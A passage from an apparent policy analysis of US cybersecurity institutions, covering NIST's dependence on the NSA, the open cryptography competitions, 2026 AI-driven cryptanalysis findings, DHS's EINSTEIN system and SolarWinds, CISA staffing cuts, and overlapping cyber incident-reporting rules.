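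But nobody outside the agency has produced *d*, and a secretive organization might choose constants in secret out of habit. In 2015 the NSA's former research director called the agency's continued support for the generator after 2007 regrettable, which is not an admission of a back door.

The design was dangerous whatever the NSA intended. In December 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and that somebody had replaced that *Q* with another in 2012. Whoever did so could probably read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

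### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the agency's main outside advisory board, to review how NIST wrote its cryptographic standards. VCAT (2014) lists the seven experts the committee assembled: Vint Cerf of Google, Edward Felten of Princeton, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Bart Preneel of the Catholic University of Leuven, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ron Rivest of MIT and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute. Rivest co-invented RSA, which the NSA had kept out of the signature standard. The panel was asked to review NIST's process and not the NSA's conduct, so it could not settle the question of the NSA's intent.

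The committee reported in July 2014. The experts had found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had led NIST to include the generator despite known concerns. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its work more carefully, involve academics and companies more, and use open competitions where appropriate. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to assess that advice, alone or with help from outside cryptographers, and reject it when necessary. The committee also told NIST's managers to seek changes to any requirement to deal with the NSA that hindered NIST's independence.

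NIST accepted the main criticism, and its acting director agreed that it had to strengthen its own expertise. By October 2014, according to Romine's *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (2014), the cryptography group had gained one new employee, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment. This was a modest start for an agency whose central problem was a shortage of people, although Romine listed plans for further hiring and research grants. NIST had also posted its current memorandum with the NSA and was re-evaluating the terms.

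The changes in procedure were more substantial. NSA employees who helped write the 2006 standard had appeared only in its acknowledgments, so readers could not tell that they were authors. NIST now promised to name every coauthor, publish public comments with its answers to them, and require public analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought that these changes "might help, but mostly they're not enough". He thought independent expertise, a change of culture at NIST, and a very different relationship with the NSA mattered more.

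### Two open competitions

NIST had already run an open competition to choose an algorithm. In 1997, it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which would replace DES. Entrants had to publish their complete designs, explain their choices and agree to let everyone use their cipher royalty-free if it won. Competitors and other cryptographers then tried to break the entries and presented their results at public conferences. NIST later used similar rules for post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should resist attack by a future quantum computer. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

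| | Advanced Encryption Standard | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Call for entries | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Entries | 21 received, 15 complete | 82 received, 69 complete |
| Later rounds | 5 finalists | 26, then 15 |
| Choice | One cipher, October 2000 | Four algorithms, July 2022; a fifth from a further round, March 2025 |
| First standards | November 2001 | August 2024 |
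| Role of the NSA | Submitted nothing; reviewed the finalists and simulated their speed in hardware | Submitted nothing; advised NIST |

Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael, the cipher that won the AES competition. A US intelligence agency was therefore unlikely to have planted a trap door in it, and the published design left little room to hide one. The NSA told NIST that all five finalists were secure enough for unclassified government data, and in 2003 it approved AES for classified information too. The agency was one of many reviewers of AES, whereas its officials had helped shape the design of DES, the reasoning for which stayed secret.

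The NSA's part in the later competition was harder to see. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its contacts with the NSA. The NSA also requires the chosen algorithms for national security systems, which is some evidence in their favor because a weakness would expose American secrets.

The outsiders' attacks exposed serious flaws in the candidates. Cryptographers broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's AES entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum evaluation, said each round led the agency to drop at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws (Johnson 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, one of the finalists, over a weekend.

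SIKE, which hid its secret in a chain of maps between elliptic curves, lasted longer. It attracted interest because its keys were unusually small. The underlying method dated from 2011. On July 5, 2022, NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven published an attack that combined a theorem from 1997 with extra points that the two parties had to reveal. The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and NIST did not standardize the scheme.

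### Openness and a small staff

NIST could not have hired enough people to attack 69 algorithms from several branches of mathematics. The competitions brought in much of that labor for little money, because breaking a well-known candidate earns academics a reputation and gives rival entrants an advantage.

But unpaid outside reviewers had also found the flaws in Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST had kept the generator. NIST already knew how to run an open process, having succeeded with AES only a few years earlier. The outcomes differed partly because a competition entry is eliminated unless its supporters can defend it in public, while a draft that a committee has already accepted stays unless someone inside removes it. Openness therefore made up for NIST's small staff in finding flaws, but did much less to help it act on them. NIST still needed enough cryptographers of its own to recognize a serious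 objection, and enough independence to act on one when the algorithm came from the NSA.

SIKE also shows how long a weakness can go unnoticed under open review. Few people understood its mathematics well, and the attack came 11 years after the method appeared. NIST tries to limit this risk by standardizing several algorithms, so that one discovery does not break them all. Competitions are also slow. The post-quantum effort took nearly eight years from the call for submissions to the first standards, and replacing the old algorithms in existing products takes years more.

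### The findings of December 2026

In 2026 that long replacement became urgent for a reason other than quantum computers. AI companies testing unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing unit that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics.

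The public learned on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on the NSA's website. The three said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. NIST did not sign the statement. The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Its guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that commonly protect websites (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A cryptographer interviewed in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

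On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

Outsiders had to guess which algorithms were involved. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new guidance with the NSA's earlier recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Google soon announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop accepting certification authorities' keys on one such curve, P-256, but gave no reason. The NSA had supplied the seeds for NIST's curves, and for years cryptographers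 suspected it of rigging the curves. Cook reported in October 2026 that work by Anthropic researchers had cleared them of that suspicion. Valsorda's inference also covers Curve25519, which Bernstein designed independently of the NSA. If Valsorda is right, the new weakness is a general one that decades of open research had missed, and it can be explained without NSA tampering.

NIST played a small public role. In its only statement up to that point, posted on December 3, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing recent research from Anthropic. It also promised an earlier schedule for retiring older algorithms. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement of confidence seems to refer to a paper Anthropic had published on November 30, not to the undisclosed findings. Soghoian also complains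 that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful source of technical information on NIST's own standards. This may be unfair to NIST's staff, who may have known more than they could publish, and any agency might withhold details that would help attackers. It is not publicly known whether NIST's cryptographers saw the findings.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information could answer. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis at least 16 years before academics published it, which is a precedent but not evidence about this case.

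The NSA has meanwhile tried to limit further discoveries. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. According to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a rule letting it see significant findings first.

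One reason for a pause is that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. But the companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA's proposed first look could matter more to NIST than the pause. Castryck and Decru published their attack on SIKE, so NIST could act on it at once. Under the proposed rule, the NSA would see a comparable finding from an AI company first and could influence when NIST's cryptographers, or anyone else, learned of it. The NSA would again have to choose between protecting a code and exploiting its flaw. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce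 Department, NIST's parent, has historically controlled the export of American cryptography.

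## Defending civilian government networks: Homeland Security, the NSA and the White House

Somebody has to watch networks for intruders, because even a good cipher does not keep them out. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, is responsible for this on civilian federal networks, but the NSA had far more people who could do it. The White House was responsible for settling disputes between the two, and it kept changing who coordinated.

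| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The lead cybersecurity post moved from the White House to Homeland Security |
| 2008 | President Bush set up a National Cyber Security Center in Homeland Security |
| 2009 | President Obama appointed a coordinator on the White House staff |
| 2018 | President Trump's first administration abolished the White House post |
| 2021 | Congress created ONCD, a White House office with a Senate-confirmed director |

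Amit Yoran, who ran Homeland Security's cyber division, quit in 2004 after one year, with a day's notice. *U.S. cybersecurity chief abruptly resigns, cites frustration* (Bridis, 2004) reports that he had told industry colleagues the department paid too little attention to computer security. The department therefore had trouble keeping cyber chiefs even before its best-known quarrel with the NSA, and Yoran's complaint was about neglect rather than a rival agency.

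### The 2008 initiative and Beckstrom's resignation

In January 2008 Bush signed a directive that began the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a set of projects to protect federal networks. Homeland Security would lead several projects for civilian networks, while defense and intelligence agencies protected their own. In *Cybersecurity Chief Resigns*, Gorman (2009) reported that the initiative was estimated to cost at least $6 billion in 2009 and $30 billion to $40 billion over the following years.

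The new center was supposed to connect the civilian, military and intelligence defenders. Its role was to "coordinate and integrate information" and encourage collaboration, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Responses to Chairman Lieberman's and Senator Collins's Questions* (2009). Accounts differ on whom its director reported to. Mark (2009), in *After Only 12 Months, Another U.S. Cyber-chief Resigns*, says it was the secretary of homeland security, while Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs* says it was two White House councils.

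Rod Beckstrom, the center's first director, was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had written about decentralized organizations and was not a security expert. He resigned in March 2009, writing to Janet Napolitano, the new secretary, that the center had received five weeks of funding in the past year because of "various roadblocks engineered within the department" and by OMB (quoted in Shachtman, 2009, *Cyber-Security Czar Quits Amid Fears of NSA Takeover*).

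In a passage reproduced by Cooper, a homeland security blogger, Beckstrom also complained that the NSA "effectively controls DHS cyber efforts" through staff on loan, the technology it supplied and a plan to move the center to an NSA building at Fort Meade. He thought an intelligence agency had the wrong culture for running and securing networks. He also thought it would threaten democracy if any one organization handled all the top-level security and monitoring of government networks. He wanted a credible civilian capability that worked with the NSA but was not controlled by it.

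Beckstrom's resignation letter gives only his side of the dispute, and a source told Shachtman that he had "jumped nanoseconds before being pushed". Homeland Security replied that it had a strong relationship with the NSA, according to *Top US cybersecurity official quits* (2009). But the contest between the agencies was real. About a week earlier, the new director of national intelligence had told Congress that the NSA, not Homeland Security, should be in charge of network defense.

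Beckstrom blamed the center's missing funds on his own department and OMB, not the NSA. Officials may have withheld money from the center because they expected the NSA to take over, though the published passages contain no such claim. They are at least as likely to have been protecting themselves, since the new center had pushed Homeland Security's existing cyber division into the background. If so, a turf fight inside the department weakened the center.

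### Exchanging staff

In 2010 Napolitano and Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, signed a *Memorandum of Agreement* between their departments that came close to the model Beckstrom had wanted. A senior Homeland Security official would work at the NSA but outside its chain of command. This official would lead a team of the department's own staff, including lawyers and privacy and civil liberties specialists, and plan operations jointly with the NSA. In return, the NSA would place a group of its specialists at Homeland Security's round-the-clock watch center, where they would still answer to the NSA.

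NIST's 1989 memorandum had let the NSA delay a standard by withholding its consent. The 2010 agreement contained no such veto and did not change either department's legal authorities. In the Associated Press's *Homeland Security and spy agency to work together* (2010), officials said that neither side gained new missions and that the purpose was to share information faster in an emergency.

The agreement was also fairly weak. It committed no money, and either department could leave on 30 days' notice. The NSA had to "consider" Homeland Security's requirements but not meet them. The Department of Defense's inspector general later found that officials had carried out activities under the agreement, including drawing up a joint action plan with goals and assigned responsibilities. This shows that the departments cooperated, but not that the networks became safer. In October 2018 the two secretaries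 signed another memorandum to clarify who did what, so eight years of exchanging staff had not settled the question.

### How EINSTEIN detects an intruder

Homeland Security's main tool for watching civilian networks was EINSTEIN, formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System. The first version, in 2003, recorded the addresses at each end, the time and the type of each connection between an agency's network and the internet. A second version, in 2009, compared traffic with known signs of attack and alerted analysts to matches. A third, from 2013, could also block some malicious traffic.

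The comparison relies on signatures, which are recognizable patterns such as a string of bits that always appears in a particular virus. If analysts notice that every copy of a malicious file contains the same unusual sequence, they load that sequence into the sensors, which raise an alarm whenever it passes. The method is simple and works well against known threats. But somebody has to find the first copy, and an attacker who changes the sequence can get past the sensors until analysts find the new version.

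The main alternative to signatures is to record what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. A computer that suddenly sends large files abroad at night would raise an alarm even if nobody had seen the attack before. NIST recommended using both approaches, along with a check on whether each type of connection behaves as it should, but EINSTEIN used only signatures.

### The 2016 audit

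GAO's *Information Security* (2016) reports an audit of EINSTEIN from June 2014 to January 2016. Homeland Security had spent more than $1.2 billion on the system by the end of fiscal year 2014 and expected to spend about $5.7 billion through 2018. The system had 228 sensors. Officials said analysts had loaded more than 9,000 signatures and kept about 2,300 switched on at any time.

The auditors checked whether EINSTEIN's signatures addressed the vulnerabilities published during 2014 for five common programs (Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office). They did not test the system by attacking a network. The signatures at least partly covered 29 of the 489 vulnerabilities, or about 6 percent. Coverage of individual programs ranged from 1.2 percent to 80 percent.

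The count gives equal weight to vulnerabilities that attackers use constantly and ones they never use, so it does not mean that EINSTEIN missed 94 percent of attacks. EINSTEIN did better when the auditors looked at 12 advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded attackers who return to a target repeatedly. It had reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four.

Homeland Security officials accepted the figures but said that EINSTEIN was never meant to cover every vulnerability. Agencies had their own detection systems for common ones, and EINSTEIN was aimed mainly at foreign governments, which often exploit flaws that have no fix yet. This defense fits the design poorly, because the same officials said there was no way to identify such a flaw, or write a signature for it, before someone announced it. A signature can still catch an attacker who exploits an unannounced flaw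 but reuses a known server or tool, which may be why the results for the 12 threats were better. Known flaws also mattered, since the department itself said in an April 2015 alert that patching could prevent as many as 85 percent of attacks that exploited unpatched common software.

Homeland Security also lacked full access to agencies' traffic. All 23 civilian agencies required to use the system had sent some traffic through the sensors, but not all of it. Agencies controlled their own routing and did not have to tell Homeland Security when they changed it. Officials also said that agencies had been unclear about what kinds of traffic they carried, and Homeland Security had not done a detailed analysis of its own. That would have made it hard to tell what normal traffic looked like, so a more sophisticated method might not have helped much without better access.

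Blocking had advanced less than detection. Only five of the 23 agencies were receiving it, and it covered e-mail and the system that translates website names into addresses, but not the content of web pages. The department had originally planned to put government equipment in internet providers' networks and use classified information to protect all types of traffic, but it dropped that plan in May 2012 because it would cost too much to run.

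EINSTEIN also duplicated some agencies' work. Many agencies already had commercial signature-based detection systems, and Homeland Security acknowledged that these probably used more signatures than EINSTEIN did. EINSTEIN added little for those agencies, though smaller agencies with weak detection of their own relied on it more.

Homeland Security's problems were the method, the cost and its limited view of other civilian agencies' networks. None of these findings suggests that the NSA was the cause, and Homeland Security could use classified as well as public information when writing signatures. The NSA might have built a better system, but it would have needed the same access to civilian agencies' networks, and those agencies would have had more reason to refuse.

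### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers got past signature-based detection by hiding malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Customers began installing the update in March. It came from a legitimate supplier with a valid digital signature, and the hidden code waited for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers. As many as 18,000 organizations installed the update. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including nine federal agencies.

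FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. EINSTEIN had raised no alarm because nobody had a signature for the altered update or for the servers it contacted. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products the same day FireEye published the details. The government had the authority to act on the intrusion but did not know about it for about nine months.

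Homeland Security's failure to detect the intrusion is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the NSA and large technology companies with excellent security staff missed it too. Homeland Security was allowed to watch federal networks but had no way to recognize the attack. The NSA had more skill, but the attackers used servers inside the United States, where the law tightly restricts what the agency may monitor. Turf fights only partly explain this gap, since the limits on the NSA protect Americans from surveillance and would remain even if the two agencies had never quarreled.

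### CISA and ONCD

CISA, which issued the order, was then two years old. Congress had created it in November 2018 by turning Homeland Security's cyber directorate into a separate agency within the department. The change gave the existing staff a clearer name and more standing, but much of CISA's power over other agencies came from a 2014 law. That law let Homeland Security issue directives requiring civilian agencies to carry out federal security policies. It also let the department install monitoring technology when an agency asked for it. OMB still oversaw agencies' security, NIST still wrote the standards, and each agency remained responsible for its own networks.

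Trump's first administration abolished the White House coordinator's position in the same year. In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber policy, argued for establishing a coordinator by statute so that a president could not abolish the position alone. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) the following year. But *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) quotes an early assessment by John Costello and Mark Montgomery that the director received "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" beyond those the president already had. The director's influence would depend on closeness to the president. Frazier adds that the office has no authority to oversee cyber spending across the executive branch.

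ONCD's first two directors, Chris Inglis and Harry Coker, had both held senior posts at the NSA. Congress had created a civilian office, but the people with the experience to run it still came largely from intelligence agencies. Trump's choice in 2025, Sean Cairncross, was a former Republican Party executive who told senators that he had no technical background in cyber. The office had 85 positions, and the president's budget proposed keeping all of them while cutting its funding by $3 million.

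Cairncross left in November 2026, and reporters heard different reasons. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the departure as amicable and said he was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, reported that he was fired after a run of technology failures. These included a nationwide halt to flights and disruptions to the NSA's classified network, though officials saw no sign of a coordinated attack. According to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, the senior White House official Stephen Miller reportedly pushed for the change because Cairncross lacked the credentials. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, says that Cairncross had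 lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security. Several of these reasons could be true at once. If Geller is right, a turf fight helped end Cairncross's tenure, but the accounts do not show how much it contributed.

President Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the new national cyber director (White House, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). Days later, Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, was due to run the office while Davies sought confirmation (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). The office had also lost its head of policy, Thomas Lind, who left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

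### Cuts that no rival asked for

By June 2025, CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). Some were fired and others quit. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the administration forced out nearly all the senior career officials and proposed a further budget cut of $700 million.

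The reasons were mostly political. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, reported that the White House was still angry over what it saw as CISA's part in suppressing conservative views, a complaint that arose from the agency's work on election misinformation. Trump had already fired CISA's first director in November 2020, after the director vouched for the security of that year's election. The administration was also cutting staff across the government. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the NSA or any other agency asked for the cuts or took over CISA's work. The NSA kept most of its staff, though the Brennan Center says its leadership was purged for political reasons.

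CISA has since tried to rebuild, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people in 2026. In September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them joined and nobody else left, they would replace about a quarter of those who had gone, and they would not have the same experience. Rebuilding one office can also weaken another. In June CISA's head of infrastructure security moved to ONCD (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*).

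The effect of the losses on the agency's work is unclear. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Democratic members of Congress asked GAO in August 2026 to investigate, complaining that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. As of November, the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. The nomination of Michael LoSapio, of the software company Palantir, was in trouble after he refused to tell senators who had won the 2020 presidential election.

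The timing helps separate the effects of rivalry with the NSA from those of the president's decisions. Competition with the NSA, which remained the stronger agency, had not stopped Homeland Security from building CISA up to a little over 3,000 employees by the start of 2025, although some of them worked on physical security. The president then cut nearly a third of the staff in about five months. Rivalry may still have done harm that is harder to measure, such as tools that nobody built because they expected the NSA to provide them. The best-documented loss from infighting is the year in which Beckstrom's center had five weeks of funding.

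### Who should be in charge

The argument for a central coordinator is that an attack can cross several agencies' responsibilities within hours, and no department can give orders to the others. Jim Langevin, the congressman who championed ONCD, argued that only a White House office with authority over policy and budgets could fix weaknesses across the government. The Solarium Commission warned that without such authority over spending, resources would be "missing, fragmented or duplicative". In the case of EINSTEIN, for example, a coordinator who controlled budgets could have made agencies route all their traffic through the sensors, or moved the money to a system that did not repeat what large agencies already had.

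Frazier proposes giving ONCD "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy by law, as Congress did for the US trade representative. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s, and Congress moved the work to the White House because it did not want trade questions decided on foreign policy grounds. The comparison is imperfect because a trade representative has a definite job, negotiating with other countries, while a cyber director mostly has to influence departments that keep their own legal duties and funding. A stronger statute also could not force a president to consult the director. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cyber risk hours before he was due to sign it, and Cairncross received no advance notice.

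Beckstrom was worried about central monitoring, which central coordination does not require. An agency that monitors every civilian network can see how officials communicate with each other and with the public. If it is also an intelligence agency, its work is mostly secret, and outsiders have little chance of finding out whether it has misused what it sees. The NSA also faces the same conflict over flaws in common software as it does over flaws in codes, because it can either report them or exploit them.

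Cooper accepted Beckstrom's description of the NSA's dominance but still thought there was little choice but to rely on the agency, because attacks were happening and Homeland Security, unlike the NSA, did not have a full-strength team. This was a strong argument in 2009. It is less convincing as a case for a permanent arrangement, given how long NIST went on depending on the NSA. The 2010 agreement was a sensible compromise, since it let Homeland Security use the NSA's skill while keeping its own staff under its own command. But it depends on having enough civilian experts to judge the NSA's advice, and CISA has fewer of them than it had in 2024.

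Clayton's interim appointment brings back part of Beckstrom's objection in a different form. While it lasts, the official responsible for coordinating CISA and the intelligence agencies when they disagree about whether to disclose a flaw also has an intelligence job. The appointment does not give the NSA any new legal power over civilian networks, and it is supposed to end when the Senate confirms a director.

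## Reporting one cyberattack to many regulators

Private companies own most of the networks behind American banks, pipelines, hospitals and telephones, and the government often learns of an attack only when the victim reports it. A victim may have to report the same attack to several federal agencies, each with its own form, deadline and definition of a reportable incident. This is the clearest case of duplication in federal cyber policy, but no agency learns of every serious attack.

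### How the rules multiplied

Until 2022 no single federal law or regulation covered incident reporting across all 16 sectors that the government calls critical infrastructure, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). Regulators wrote rules one sector at a time, under laws that gave them different jobs:

- The Department of Health and Human Services protects patients' privacy, so hospitals and insurers must tell it when they expose medical records.
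- The FCC wants telephone networks to keep working, so carriers must report large outages. It also makes them tell law enforcement when somebody steals customers' calling records.
- The bank regulators wanted early warning of trouble that might spread from one bank to others, and adopted a notification rule in 2021.
- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, ordered major pipeline operators to report incidents after ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack interrupted gasoline deliveries across much of the Southeast.
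- The SEC decided in July 2023 that investors should learn promptly of any incident that could affect a company's value.

These overlapping requirements could arise without a turf fight, because an agency could add a reporting rule without taking anything from another, and the victims did most of the extra paperwork.

The dispute became public when Congress tried to collect the reports in one place. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, makes CISA the recipient. Congress passed it despite public opposition from Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, and Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, who objected that victims would not have to report to the FBI as well.

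Under the act, companies that CISA's rule covers must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Any federal agency that receives an incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA is then supposed to look for patterns and warn other likely targets without naming the victim. None of these duties begins until CISA's final rule takes effect.

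The act left the older rules in place, so by itself it adds one more report. To limit repetition, Congress let a company skip the report to CISA if it gives another agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. Congress also created a council of agencies, led by Homeland Security, to find duplicate requirements and propose ways to align them.

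### The count of September 2023

The council delivered its report in September 2023, eight months late. Officials said it was late because the agencies involved took longer than expected to review and clear it. The council had found 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 federal agencies and seven more under consideration (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). No company faces all 45, but eight agencies had requirements for financial companies, and TSA alone had eight for different kinds of transport.

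The law firm Wiley Rein, in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), quotes the definition of duplication used for these findings: rules that make the same entity "report the same incident to more than one federal agency". That definition is broader than GAO's usual one, which requires identical activities or services. If a bank tells its regulator that its systems are down and tells investors what the failure will cost, the council would call that duplication, but GAO might only call it overlap. The council's definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it counts agencies rather than reports. FCC rules can require two separate reports for a telephone outage that exposes customers' records.

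The council's comparison of the rules is more informative than the total. It found differences in four areas:

| | How the requirements differed |
|---|---|
| Definition | Some rules covered a "substantial loss", others a "disruption" or a "serious impact"; for some, possible harm was enough |
| Trigger | The clock could start when the company discovered the incident, when it reasonably believed one had happened, or when it formally determined that the incident was reportable |
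| Deadline | From "immediately" to the end of the calendar year; one hour for some energy companies, and a week to two months for many privacy breaches |
| Method | Web portals, secure file transfer, e-mail, fax, telephone or post; most agencies did not accept another agency's form |

The council recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a common form, and a standard deadline of 72 hours after a company reasonably believes that such an incident has occurred. Agencies could set shorter deadlines for threats to public safety and longer ones for some data breaches. The council also told Congress that existing statutes prevented some agencies from adopting these terms, and asked for a law to let them.

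### A ransomware attack on a bank

Suppose a company listed on a stock exchange owns a national bank. Early on a Monday in a week without holidays, attackers encrypt systems that the two share. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates the bank, and the Federal Reserve supervises the parent. The decision times in this example are hypothetical, but the deadlines come from federal rules.

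| Time | What happens | Whom the company must tell, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. (hour 0) | Staff find encrypted servers and a ransom note | Nobody yet |
| Monday, 10 a.m. (hour 4) | The bank and its parent determine that the attack has materially disrupted their business | The 36-hour banking clock starts |
| Tuesday, 10 p.m. (hour 40) | Banking deadline | The bank notifies the OCC and the parent notifies the Federal Reserve, by e-mail, telephone or similar means, with no set form |
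| Wednesday, noon (hour 54) | The company pays the ransom | The payment starts no 24-hour federal clock yet |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. (hour 82) | Executives determine that the attack is material to investors | The SEC's clock of four business days starts |
| The next Wednesday, 5:30 p.m. (about hour 227) | SEC deadline | The parent files a public Form 8-K on the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of the attack |
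| Day 30, or day 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect | Deadline for reporting suspicious activity | The bank sends a confidential electronic form to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network |

The SEC's reporting period starts 78 hours after the banking regulators' period, although both cover the same attack. The executives have some control over when the SEC's period starts, because they decide when they know enough to call the attack material, but the SEC forbids unreasonable delay. If the attackers also took customer data, the bank may have to notify its customers, and state laws add their own deadlines.

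No rule in the table requires the company to tell CISA or the FBI during the first week, when a warning would be most useful to other banks. Once CISA's rule takes effect, a covered company in this position would have to report the attack to CISA by 10 a.m. on Thursday and the payment by noon. Its notice to the OCC probably could not replace these reports, because a short telephone call is unlikely to contain substantially similar information.

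A pipeline owner would face a different sequence. TSA's directive requires the operator to report to CISA. The deadline was originally 12 hours, and TSA later extended it to 24. The parent company would still have to file with the SEC, and Simon and colleagues note that natural gas facilities may also have to notify the Department of Energy.

### Different facts for different purposes

Regulators defend separate reports by saying that each needs different facts. This argument is fairly sound for the bank. The OCC needs to know by Tuesday night whether customers can reach their money, but it doesn't need a description of the malicious code. Investors want to know what the attack will cost, which the company cannot estimate by then. The Treasury wants to trace the payment. CISA needs technical details, such as how the attackers got in, to warn other companies.

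The defense is weaker for the basic facts. GAO lists five kinds of information that agencies request: who is reporting, what the incident did, who was behind it, how affected people can protect themselves, and how the victim responded. A bank regulator has little use for advice to patients, but almost every agency needs to know who was attacked and what happened. The council proposed a common form for these facts, with extra modules for agencies that need more. Victims would not have to repeat themselves, and agencies would not all have to collect the same information.

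Different purposes can also justify some of the different deadlines. Nuclear plant operators have between one and eight hours to report, and it would be foolish to give them 72 hours just for consistency. The benefit of having three kinds of reporting trigger, or separate portals, is harder to see.

The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorized event that "jeopardizes" a company's systems or information, while the bank regulators' rule requires actual harm. If an intruder gains access to a bank's records but disrupts nothing, the intrusion could therefore meet the SEC's definition without requiring the bank to notify the OCC. But the SEC requires an 8-K only for material incidents, so the difference affects fewer public reports than the definitions suggest.

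In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five financial trade associations asked the SEC to abolish its special item for incident reports and its annual disclosure about cyber risk management. They argued that companies should share operational details confidentially with regulators, and that general securities law already requires companies to disclose material incidents. According to LexBlog, they also complained that the four-day deadline forces companies to publish while they are still fighting the intruder. In November 2023, before the deadline took effect, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

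The associations represent companies that would rather disclose less. A confidential report to the OCC does not inform shareholders. The SEC also lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and the attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. Still, the publicity from an SEC filing does real harm that the other reports do not. A common form could combine much of what the OCC, the Treasury and CISA need, but the SEC's report would have to stay separate because the attackers can read it.

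### Where the efforts to align the rules stand
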